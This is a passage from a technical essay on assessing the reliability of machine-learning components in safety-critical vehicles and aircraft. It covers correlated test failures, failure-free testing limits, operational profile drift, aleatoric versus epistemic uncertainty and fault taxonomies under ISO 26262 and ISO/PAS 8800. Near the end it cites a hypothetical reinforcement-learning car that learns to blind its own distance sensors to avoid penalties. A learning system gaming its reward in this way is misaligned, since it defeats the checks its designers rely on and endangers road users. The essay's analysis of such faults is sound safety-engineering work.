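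| How the misses fall | Network misses 10% of images, system requires 6 detections | Network misses 20% of images, system requires 4 detections |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 1 sign in 100 is invisible to the network, other misses independent | about 1% | about 1% |
| Each sign is missed in every image or in none | 10% | 20% |

In the second column, the same network fails on either 6 signs in 100,000 or one sign in five with the same error rate per image, so that rate alone doesn't determine how often the network fails on a sign. The middle row matters most in practice because it shows the effect of a few signs that the network can't recognise from any view. If one sign in 5,000 is like this, those signs alone account for all the failures Pai's target allows, and no voting rule over the 12 images will help.

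Pai accepts that successive images are "identically distributed but not independent" because they come from one scene, so the binomial model's condition does not hold. He defends the model on the grounds that he uses it to set requirements and not to check them. Developers must test the finished component on real, dependent image sequences.

Pai also argues that the requirements are sound because random behaviour lies between two extremes. In the best case, the network generalises perfectly and the system confirms every sign. In the worst case, the network fails consistently and the system rejects every sign. He concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour are the minimum, "being the tolerable worst-case".

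That conclusion is too strong for the requirement on single images. A network can miss 10 percent of images, as Pai allows, and still fail on 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the target. His requirements also include the target itself, a probability below 0.0002 of missing a sign, and a component that passes that test is acceptable however its misses cluster. But then the test on whole signs provides the assurance, and the error rate per image is only a design aid. A supplier who relied only on the error rate per image would have shown very little about safety.

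Failures cluster in this way in ordinary software too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews studies of this clustering going back to 1988. Inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, in what is called a failure region. A system's surroundings change gradually, so once its inputs enter such a region, they stay there for a while.

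Independence is more plausible when each approach to a sign, rather than each image, counts as one trial. Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption for a system that acts on rare demands, if its state and surroundings reset between them, and an approach is closer to such a demand than an image is. But two approaches on the same foggy morning are not independent, and an aircraft that passes the same sign every day may repeat the same error.

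### What failure-free testing can show

Engineers usually check a small failure probability by running many demands and seeing whether any fail. If the true probability is x and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when x is about 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After n demands without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n.

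For Pai's target this means 15,000 approaches to signs without a missed warning. With one miss, the required total rises to about 24,000, provided that the developers do not change the network. If they retrain it to remove the miss, they have a new model and the count starts again. Less strict targets require much less testing. Braband and Schäbe gave the algorithm in a SIL 1 function a share of 0.05, which needs about 60 independent demands without a failure. The same equal split at SIL 4 needs 60,000.

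The failure-free hours that Braband and Schäbe cite for functions in continuous use also follow from this rule. Three million hours without a failure put the rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, and 300 million put it below 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of SIL 4. The lenient end of SIL 1 would need only 300,000 hours, and the strict end of SIL 4 would need 3 billion. A thousand vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would accumulate 3 million hours in 300 days, but 300 million would take them 82 years.

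Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing cannot confirm the reliability that life-critical software needs. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a thousand copies running without a break would take about 340 years to complete the 3 billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered what an assessor should believe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. Both arguments apply to learned components because neither depends on how the software was made. Neural networks are harder to assess because engineers can learn less from inspecting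 their design.

All these numbers assume independent tests, and doubt about that assumption can make successful tests reduce confidence in a claim. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75 percent confident, before testing, that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The assessor wants to claim SIL 4, a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, every success raises the assessor's confidence, but if the assessor allows for some chance that tests succeed or fail together, confidence rises at first and then falls with further successes.

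A million successes in a row could mean that the system fails rarely and independently, or that all the tests share one outcome. A system that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has a chance of only about 0.000045 of passing a million tests. A mediocre system whose tests all share one outcome is as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one. Tests might share an outcome because the cases are all easy or because the procedure for checking the answers overlooks failures. After a million successes, an assessor who gave the second explanation even a 1 percent chance at the start should find it far more likely than the first.

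The calculation uses the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with what the assessor is willing to state, so it describes a worst case. Salako and Zhao (2022) argue in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

Confidence does not collapse in this way if the assessor can believe that the system might contain no faults, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao allow for this possibility in a simple reactor protection system, but not in self-driving cars, because these rely on imperfect machine learning. For such cars, a few isolated failures among a very large number of miles can eventually support more confidence than a record with no failures, because they show that the outcomes are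 not completely dependent on one another.

### When the operational profile changes

A failure probability measured under one profile is not valid under another. Suppose the town where 0.1 percent of pedestrians are backlit builds a new road running east to west, and the share rises to 2 percent in the rush hour. The classifier's failure probability then rises twentyfold, although the classifier has not changed. An estimate from tests on the old roads would now be too low, even if it was accurate when it was made.

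Schäbe links systematic failures to probability by describing two ways in which a figure from one setting can fail to hold in another. The probability law may still exist but have different values, as when a machine part carries a heavier load in service than it did in the laboratory. Or a single strong influence, such as a hacker attacking the system, may leave no probability law at all. On this view, measures against systematic failures also keep conditions stable enough for the calculated rates to stay valid, an effect the standards committees hardly intended.

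Schäbe writes only about hardware, but both threats also apply to learned components. If backlit pedestrians become more common, the values of Pr_X(x) change. An attacker who knows which pictures the network gets wrong can present one of them whenever he likes, so the input is no longer random. The formula would then give a failure probability of 1 for that demand, regardless of the average over ordinary traffic.

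Reliability models for learned components respond by keeping the two terms of the formula apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, introduced a method that Dong and colleagues then extended. It divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the model errs within each cell, and weights each estimate by the probability that an input falls there:

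λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the error rate in cell i and Opᵢ is that cell's share of the operational profile. If the profile changes, the engineers can update the weights and keep the error rates. For the town, they would replace 0.1 percent with 2 percent and get the new failure probability without testing the classifier again. This works well for gradual change among familiar conditions, but it doesn't help with conditions that nobody tested, because those have no reliable error rate to weight.

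The weakness shows in how the method treats cells that contain no labelled examples. Dong and colleagues have the model label random points in such a cell and take the majority label as correct. If the model gives the same wrong label throughout the cell, the method counts no errors there, even though safety engineers worry about this kind of consistent error on unfamiliar inputs.

Their demonstration gives some reason for concern. The task, which Braband's employer Siemens Mobility had set as a challenge, was to classify points in a square and put an upper limit on the error probability. With 62,500 cells, the method gave an upper limit of about 0.0049 at 97.5 percent confidence, but the model's error rate on test data was 0.018, more than three times as high. The test error rate estimates the same probability if the test points followed the operational profile. Dong and colleagues attribute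 the gap to the model's robustness, its tendency to give the same answer to slightly altered inputs. This tendency does not prevent errors where that answer is wrong.

Photographs are harder still, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested the model around a random sample of images. The resulting probability depends on the compression and the sample as well as the model. Pai mentions a 2024 method by Scheerer and colleagues that derives lower limits on reliability from conformal prediction, a technique that attaches error guarantees to individual predictions. He describes both methods as ways to assess a trained component from data, which do not establish what the whole system requires of that component.

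Pai's remedy for a drifting profile is for developers to describe the intended operating conditions carefully and state the failure probability only for a period in which they expect those conditions to hold. Salako and Zhao point to statistical methods for carrying evidence into a new setting when there are grounds to believe that the system will do no worse there, but such grounds are hard to establish for a neural network.

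Another option is to update the probability while the system runs. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for an unpiloted aircraft that follows the centreline of a runway in a flight simulator. A network uses images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, and a separate statistical model calculates the probability that the true distance is under two metres. The statistical model links each moment to the one before, so it doesn't treat successive images as independent. It also monitors for images unlike those in the training data and gives them less weight as evidence of the aircraft's position.

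When the readings come from unfamiliar conditions, the model spreads its probability evenly over nine bands of possible position. That is better than repeating an outdated figure, but seven of the nine bands lie within the two-metre limit, so an even spread still gives a probability of about 78 percent that the aircraft is on course. The operators would have to set the threshold for intervening well above that.

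## Does the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty settle the matter?

The split does not settle the matter, because it concerns whether someone could learn more about an outcome in advance, while random and systematic failures differ in their causes and in what removes them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as the next roll of a fair die, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether a die is fair, which someone could find out by rolling it many times.

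The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty appeals to engineers who find that the older one between random and systematic failures suits machine learning badly. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that engineers used to look mainly for random hardware failures and design faults. They argue that systems which perceive and decide need a wider analysis, built on reducing uncertainty to acceptable levels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give "statistical" as another name for aleatoric and "systematic" as another name for epistemic, and Rueß and Burton also gloss epistemic as "systematic" in a footnote. This shared vocabulary makes it tempting to equate aleatoric uncertainty with random failure and epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure.

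Engineers used the distinction long before it reached neural networks. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews a method of earthquake hazard analysis that keeps the two kinds separate throughout the calculation. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), the terms became popular in machine learning after work by Gal and by Kendall and Gal in 2016 and 2017. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as minimising both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it.

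### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

To put numbers on the two kinds, developers often train an ensemble, a set of networks for the same task that differ in their random starting values. Each member gives a probability for each class. If there are two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy of the prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits when the member is certain and 1 bit when it gives both classes 50 percent. For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, the usual decomposition is

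H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + I

The left side of the formula is the total uncertainty. Researchers treat the average entropy of the members as the aleatoric part and the remainder, the mutual information I, as the epistemic part. The mutual information grows as the members disagree more. The formula is still in standard use, for example in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026).

Suppose an ensemble has to decide whether the road ahead is empty.

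| Members' probability for "empty road" | Total | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give 99%, half give 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All give 99%, but a backlit pedestrian is there | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

When all ensemble members give 50 percent, the image may be too blurred for anyone to read. When they contradict each other, more training data would probably help, and the car can slow down in the meantime. When all of them are confident that the road is empty and they are wrong, both uncertainty estimates are low and the car drives on. The estimates would be the same if the road were empty, because the calculation uses only the members' outputs, not the correct label.

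In the ordinary sense, the shared mistake is epistemic, since more backlit pedestrians in the training data might have prevented it. But machine learning researchers usually use the term for uncertainty that remains about the parameters after training, as *Machine Learning* (2025) explains when comparing their usage with physicists'. Ten networks with the same blind spot have different parameters but still make the same mistake.

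Some safety researchers have added further categories for such cases. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) adds a third type, "ontological" uncertainty. Rueß and Burton use "ontological" for gaps in a specification that come from conditions nobody knew about. In *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, Burton (2022) distinguishes uncertainty with a known probability distribution, uncertainty that engineers can only describe through plausible scenarios, and a system's lack of awareness that its knowledge is uncertain at all. Burton's slides limit the estimation of uncertainty during operation to the first kind, while lack of awareness requires measures outside the system.

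### A brake failure can be either

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety method for a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They classify a brake failure as aleatoric because collecting more data will not make it less likely. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the exact diameter of the wheels, which the car needs to measure its speed and can estimate more accurately as it drives.

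The reason they give does not distinguish the two examples, because collecting data doesn't change the diameter of a wheel either. Data only improves what someone knows, and how much anyone can know about a brake depends on what information the analysis uses. A planner who has only the fleet's failure records can estimate how many brakes will fail this year but not which ones. A mechanic who measures the brake pads and fluid pressure can identify the cars most at risk. Uncertainty about the same failure is therefore aleatoric for the planner and largely epistemic for the mechanic.

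Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) accept this dependence in *Aleatory or epistemic?* and build it into their definition. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory (the usual spelling among engineers) if not. A single estimate can also involve both kinds. Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind loads on a building in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind varies by chance, but engineers infer its long-term statistics from limited records, so those statistics are epistemically uncertain.

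Learned components show the same dependence on the model. Suppose a person and a post look the same in a camera image taken at dusk. For a network that receives only this image, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Adding a thermal camera separates the two and reduces the aleatoric uncertainty, but the network must now learn from combinations of image and temperature, which the same number of examples covers more thinly. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes this exchange for any added input, which separates the classes but enlarges the empty regions between examples. A slide by Douglas (2017), *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*, illustrates a similar transfer as prediction methods become more sophisticated.

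The IEC 61508 classes do not change in this way. A worn brake is a random hardware failure whether or not a mechanic has measured it. Aleatoric uncertainty also does not imply a random failure. The uncertainty was aleatoric when the person was mistaken for a post, but the mistake fits the definition of a systematic failure because a design change (the thermal camera) removes the cause.

Another reason to reject the translation is that the failure probability has both aleatoric and epistemic parts. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) divides a classifier's expected error, which is its failure probability, into three parts. The Bayes error remains even for the best possible classifier, because some images have no single correct label, and the paper attributes it to aleatoric uncertainty. The approximation error arises because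 the chosen type of network cannot represent the ideal function exactly, and the estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. The paper attributes both to epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the classifier fails on 5 percent of demands, with 1 percentage point from the Bayes error and 4 from the other two. An engineer who treated only the aleatoric part as random, and left out the rest as systematic, would enter 0.01 in the calculation instead of 0.05, even though all of these errors occur on the road.

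### Three meanings of "random"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "random", which has separate meanings in safety engineering, measurement and machine learning.

| Meaning | What varies by chance | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | When a part breaks | A relay's contacts weld together | Better parts, or a second relay |
| Random measurement error | Repeated readings of one quantity | A depth camera's readings scatter by 10 millimetres | Averaging several readings |
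| Aleatoric uncertainty | The right answer for inputs that look the same to the model | A shape at dusk is sometimes a person and sometimes a post | A further sensor |

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) conflates several of these. The white paper discusses random measurement errors alongside flipped bits in memory and the random hardware failures of ISO 26262. It also equates systematic error with bias, a measurement term that has a precise counterpart in machine learning.

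If a rangefinder gives readings around 10.2 metres for a wall 10 metres away, the average excess of 0.2 metres is its bias, or systematic error. The scatter around 10.2 metres is its random error, and the variance measures it. For a learned model, the thing to repeat is the training. Imagine many networks, each trained on its own sample of data, that estimate the distance to the same pedestrian. The expected squared error is then

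E[(f̂(x) − y)²] = bias² + variance + noise

Here f̂(x) is the estimate of a network picked at random and y is the measured distance. The bias is the gap between the networks' average estimate and the average of y for such images. The variance measures how widely the networks' estimates scatter around their average, and the noise is the variation in y that the image does not determine. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away and the estimates average 33 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, averaging ten independently trained networks reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3 metres, but the result is still 3 metres too high on average.

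This undermines the translation of epistemic as systematic. Disagreement among ensemble members estimates variance, which in the language of measurement is the random part of the error, yet researchers call it epistemic or systematic uncertainty. Bias, the systematic part, appears in neither term of the entropy decomposition. When all the members miss the backlit pedestrian, their shared error is an example of bias.

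A manufacturer that trains one network, freezes it and installs it in every car has drawn one value from the scattered estimates that different training runs would give. If that network puts the pedestrian at 34 metres, the 4-metre excess is a fixed error in every copy, even though 1 metre of it came from chance in training.

### Can the two be measured separately?

Even someone who only wants to know whether more data would help needs separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the entropy decomposition can give badly wrong answers when training data are scarce, because the average entropy of the members is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after training on unlimited data.

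Suppose a learner has seen no tosses of a coin and considers every probability of heads equally likely. Its total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit. The entropy averaged over all the possible coins is about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits, the mutual information, as epistemic. Enough tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads and none of it if the coin is fair, so the figure of 0.28 bits is wrong for either coin, although it is right on average over all the coins the learner considers possible. In simulations with 1 to 1,000 observations, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that such errors shrink as data accumulate. The mutual information is still useful for choosing which examples to label next, and they found that it did this better than total entropy.

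They also criticise the field for using each word for several mathematical quantities. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, uses a yes-or-no problem with a single input to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. For example, if a coin has either two heads or two tails, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit when measured by disagreement between the remaining explanations, but tiny when measured by how much data is needed to decide between them, since one toss is enough. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports a 2023 proposal to drop the two categories and place uncertainties on a spectrum.

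Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead start from the decision and measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose needless braking has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000. At a 1 percent probability of a pedestrian, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the prediction looks nearly certain. But driving on has an expected loss of 10 and braking 0.99, so the car should brake. On this measure, uncertainty is greatest when the probability is about one in 1,000, where both actions have the same expected loss, rather than at 50 percent. The measure still relies on the model's own probabilities, and Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust a model.

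Experiments on real networks have also found the two estimates hard to separate. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For each of the twelve methods that allow the entropy decomposition, they ranked the ImageNet test images by aleatoric and by epistemic estimate. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

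Some of this correlation may be real, because ImageNet contains few images that people find ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues compared the epistemic estimates from a related decomposition with disagreement among human labellers, and concluded that at most 0.45 of the correlation was inevitable. That limit relies on the models' own epistemic estimates, which are themselves in doubt. They also found one pair of separate methods with a correlation of only 0.15. But the epistemic method in that pair was trained on image corruptions of the same severity as those in the test for unfamiliar images, and it lost its lead on that test when the severity rose by one step.

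de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject correlation as a test. If ambiguous images also tend to be unfamiliar, two perfect estimates will rise and fall together. Checking each estimate only against its own kind of uncertainty is no better, because total uncertainty would pass both checks without separating anything. They therefore changed one kind at a time. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained networks on between 1 and 100 percent of the data. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled between 0 and 100 percent of the labels. They did this on four data sets, with four ways of approximating an ensemble, and repeated each experiment five times.

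No method fully separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. With the entropy decomposition, the aleatoric estimate should have stayed constant as the amount of data changed, but it correlated with the epistemic uncertainty at about 0.6. A rival method, in which the network also learns a variance for its class scores, did worse, as its epistemic estimate correlated with the label noise at above 0.725. In a further test on ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch produced an epistemic estimate unaffected by aleatoric uncertainty, although its aleatoric estimate was still affected by epistemic uncertainty. This result is better than the correlations of Mucsányi and colleagues suggested, and the objection to their test is sound, but both groups found failures in the formula most people use.

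The failures matter when the car has to choose a response. In an example from de Jong and colleagues, the system should ask a person about an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar, and take another picture if an object is hidden from view. A system that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty may send a person a picture that nobody can interpret.

In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues pointed out one problem with the formula itself. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit. If every member gives 50 percent, the average entropy is already 1 bit, so the epistemic part has to be 0. Networks that have learned to output 50 percent for unfamiliar inputs would therefore appear to have no epistemic uncertainty.

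### What safety engineers do with the distinction

Werling and colleagues write that telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart can be difficult and is "not crucial", because both go into the same estimate of risk. They use the distinction to keep the chance of a failure separate from doubt about how large that chance is. In one of their examples, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. They treat uncertainty about whether a sensor will miss the pedestrian as aleatoric, and uncertainty about the sensor's miss probability as epistemic.

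In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If every miss probability was equally plausible before the test, a sensor with k misses in n encounters has an expected miss probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The three values are therefore 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The system fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian, and if they fail independently, the probability of this is

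p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole system without using its structure would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, 100 times as many. The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis because the sensors work on different principles. If heavy spray, for example, blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the system's failure probability would be about ten times higher. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of including no such case.

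Used this way, the distinction helps engineers decide whether to test more or to redesign. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters and one with 100 misses in 100,000 both have an expected miss probability of about 0.001. The first sensor's true miss probability could easily be far lower, and further tests might show this. The second sensor's is well established, and only a better sensor or a better model will reduce it. Engineers can reach both conclusions without deciding whether the misses are random or systematic.

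DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence - Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), gives the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a minor place. The specification comes from a consortium under DIN, the German standards institute. Its main text covers sources of uncertainty and sets requirements on matters such as calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence. The split appears in an informative annex, which imposes no requirements. Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute that provided the consortium's deputy chairman, says the document's benefits include a practical classification of sources of uncertainty and examples that use the uncertainty wrappers described earlier.

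Sorting risks by source is often more useful to engineers because it shows them where to intervene. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) recommend separating risks that come from the open world, which any automated car would face, from risks specific to learned components, such as gaps in the training data. The risk that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van belongs to the first group. The risk that a network misses backlit pedestrians because its training data included few of them belongs to the second, and its developers know to start with the data.

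Calibration, unlike the entropy decomposition, compares predictions with the correct labels. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 99 percent of the time when it gives a probability of 99 percent. If an ensemble is right only 90 percent of the time at that probability, a labelled test set will show that it is overconfident. But calibration is an average. Of 10,000 images that a calibrated ensemble labels "empty road" with 99 percent confidence, 100 will be wrong, and all 100 could show backlit pedestrians. DIN SPEC 92005 excludes uncertainty criteria for safety functions from its scope, and gives the detection of people in a hazardous area as an example of such a function.

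## Where is the fault in a component that has no specification?

The fault in a learned component is rarely in one place. When a classifier misses a backlit pedestrian, its developers might blame the training images, the labels, the loss function or the parameters, and changing any of these could have prevented the miss. Which one they call the fault depends partly on where they can make a repair.

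*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the chain of fault, error and failure that dependability engineers use. It gives the usual definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide which of several causes to call the fault. A fault is dormant until some input activates it, and solid if the activation is reproducible. By these definitions, a frozen classifier's weakness with backlit figures is dormant at noon and active at sunset. It is also solid, because replaying the stored image produces the same miss.

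The chain of faults and failures continues from one component to the next. When the classifier fails, its wrong label becomes a fault for the software that uses it, such as the program that decides when to brake.

### Failure without a complete specification

A failure is a departure from correct service. An engineer can check whether a shutdown unit failed by comparing the pressure at which it acted with the limit in its specification. A pedestrian detector has no comparable specification, since no document lists the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian.

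ISO 26262 assumes that developers specify each component fully and verify it against that specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) takes up an argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that perception may be impossible to specify fully. People learn what a pedestrian is from examples as well as rules, and a rule about upright posture would leave out someone in a wheelchair. The paper suggests that such functions may require machine learning, and that the standard should then accept partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet (2.7 metres), the software can reject any taller detection. That rule catches a lamp post mistaken for a person, but it doesn't help when the classifier misses a person.

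The 2004 taxonomy covers a missing specification better than ISO 26262 does. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from the specification that describes the function. A service can comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the specification contains the fault. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A car that drives into a woman pushing a bicycle has failed even if no requirement mentioned such a person. Disputes are more likely over an image of a mannequin in a shop window or a child half hidden by a hedge, which two people might label differently.

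Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, narrows the room for dispute with a contract between the learned system M and its surroundings:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for assumptions about the operating conditions and G for what the output must satisfy whenever those assumptions hold. To turn "detect a pedestrian in the road" into such a guarantee, developers have to decide which characteristics make a pedestrian, and at what distance and degree of concealment the system must detect one. They also have to decide how many consecutive misclassifications they can tolerate, so a single wrong label may not count as a failure. The weak point is A, because if the developers assume that people cross only at crossings, a system that misses anyone who crosses elsewhere still fulfils its contract.

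Errors, the middle term of the chain, are also hard to identify. Engineers can check a stored temperature against the real one, but nobody has specified what the intermediate values in a neural network should be. So engineers can usually recognise an error only by comparing the network's output with a label from a person.

### Six candidates

To help test whether something is the fault, we can ask whether changing it would remove the failure and whether an engineer could have found it beforehand. The 150-bar limit in the shutdown specification meets both conditions, since correcting it removes the failure and a careful reader could have spotted it. The table applies the same test to a classifier that misses backlit pedestrians. The weights in the table's last row are the parameters that set how strongly one unit of a network influences the next.

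| Candidate | Would changing it remove the failure? | Could an engineer have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: no mention of low sun | Only if the developers also change the data or the tests | Yes, if someone thinks of low sun |
| Training data: few backlit pedestrians | Probably, after retraining | Yes, by counting, if someone thinks of the category |
| Labels: annotators overlooked backlit figures | Probably, after retraining | Yes, by having others label a sample again |
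| Training objective: a missed person costs no more than a false alarm | Partly, and false alarms will increase | Yes, because people wrote it |
| Architecture: the network receives too coarse an image | Only if the finer image shows the person | Sometimes, by experiment |
| Weights | Yes | No |

Changing the weights is sure to work, because every other remedy acts through them. But no single weight is wrong. Suppose a very small classifier reports a pedestrian when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least 1, where x₁ and x₂ measure two features of the image and both weights are 1. A backlit pedestrian with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5 scores 0.9, so the classifier misses her. An engineer could correct this just by raising w₁ to 1.25, raising w₂ to 1.2, or lowering the threshold to 0.9.

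The three repairs differ in what else they change. A postbox with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.1 also scored 0.9, and the classifier rightly ignored it. Raising w₁ increases its score to 1.1 and makes it a false alarm, and so does lowering the threshold. Raising w₂ increases its score only to 0.92, so it is still ignored. Nothing inside the classifier shows that one of the three numbers, rather than another, is the mistake. In a large network, the choice is among millions of weights. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce very different parameters that behave much alike, so developers cannot list the correct values to check against.

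The training data are easier to inspect. Salay and colleagues describe a trained model as "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. A training set without backlit pedestrians therefore resembles a specification with a missing clause. Developers can write requirements and check the data against them, but they will only check for the categories they have thought of. Wrong labels can be harder to notice than missing images. If the same annotators overlooked backlit pedestrians in both the training and test sets, the test will count the classifier's misses as correct answers.

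Faults in the objective are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. The fault is in the reward, because the training succeeded in maximising it. An engineer can read the reward function beforehand, but would need some imagination to foresee this behaviour.

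No candidate passes both parts of the test as cleanly as the 150-bar limit does. Engineers can find the causes that people wrote or collected, but a correction to one of these affects the component's behaviour only through retraining. They can find out whether the correction worked only by testing the retrained component.

### The insufficiency as the fault

Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning introduces new kinds of fault but no new failure modes. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set have no counterpart in ordinary programs. A connection that changes at random while the network is running is a conventional fault in the underlying software, although it looks like a new kind. The only effect any of these faults can have is to make the component give an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures already take that form, so Salay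 and colleagues conclude that the existing failure analysis in ISO 26262 applies.

This conclusion helps the engineer who designs the rest of the vehicle, because a second sensor or a limit on speed may contain the effects of a wrong label whether it comes from bad data or a bad line of code. It is less helpful to someone who has to find the cause.

Burton adapts the 2004 chain for that purpose. A limitation in the training data or the architecture causes an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives an erroneous output. Later software may compensate, for instance by suppressing the output for an unfamiliar image or by checking whether the output is plausible. A failure occurs only if this compensation is inadequate and the system can act unsafely. In this scheme, the insufficiency serves as the fault, and the data are one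 of its causes. The older standards still cover hardware faults and program bugs in the computer that runs the model.

This lets engineers name a fault without locating it, which is useful for a network whose weights nobody can interpret. But the reasoning can be circular. If developers know of a "weakness with backlit figures" only because the classifier missed a few of them, the phrase is just another name for those misses. It becomes an explanation when developers can use it to predict new misses. To test it, they could photograph a thousand new pedestrians against a low sun and a thousand in ordinary light. If the classifier misses 300 of the first group and 10 of the second, the insufficiency is real, and the developers can use the result to decide when the car should slow down.

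ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach. Under it, developers address malfunctions of an AI system by extending ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. For the insufficiencies, the document proposes a causal model from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. Clause 6.7 sets out a cause-and-effect chain, followed by classes of root cause. The document groups its definitions under "root cause", "error" and "failure", with "root cause" in the place of "fault" in the 2004 taxonomy. It also gives data sets their own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance, with a separate safety analysis, so developers look for faults in the data, where the table above suggests they have the best chance of finding them.

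### Errors that matter only if they last

A car that misses a pedestrian in one image can brake slightly harder after the next. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) therefore model errors by judging a whole sequence of outputs, though they keep the wrong output as the basic unit. Czarnecki was also one of the three researchers who had found nothing new in the failure modes of machine learning in 2017.

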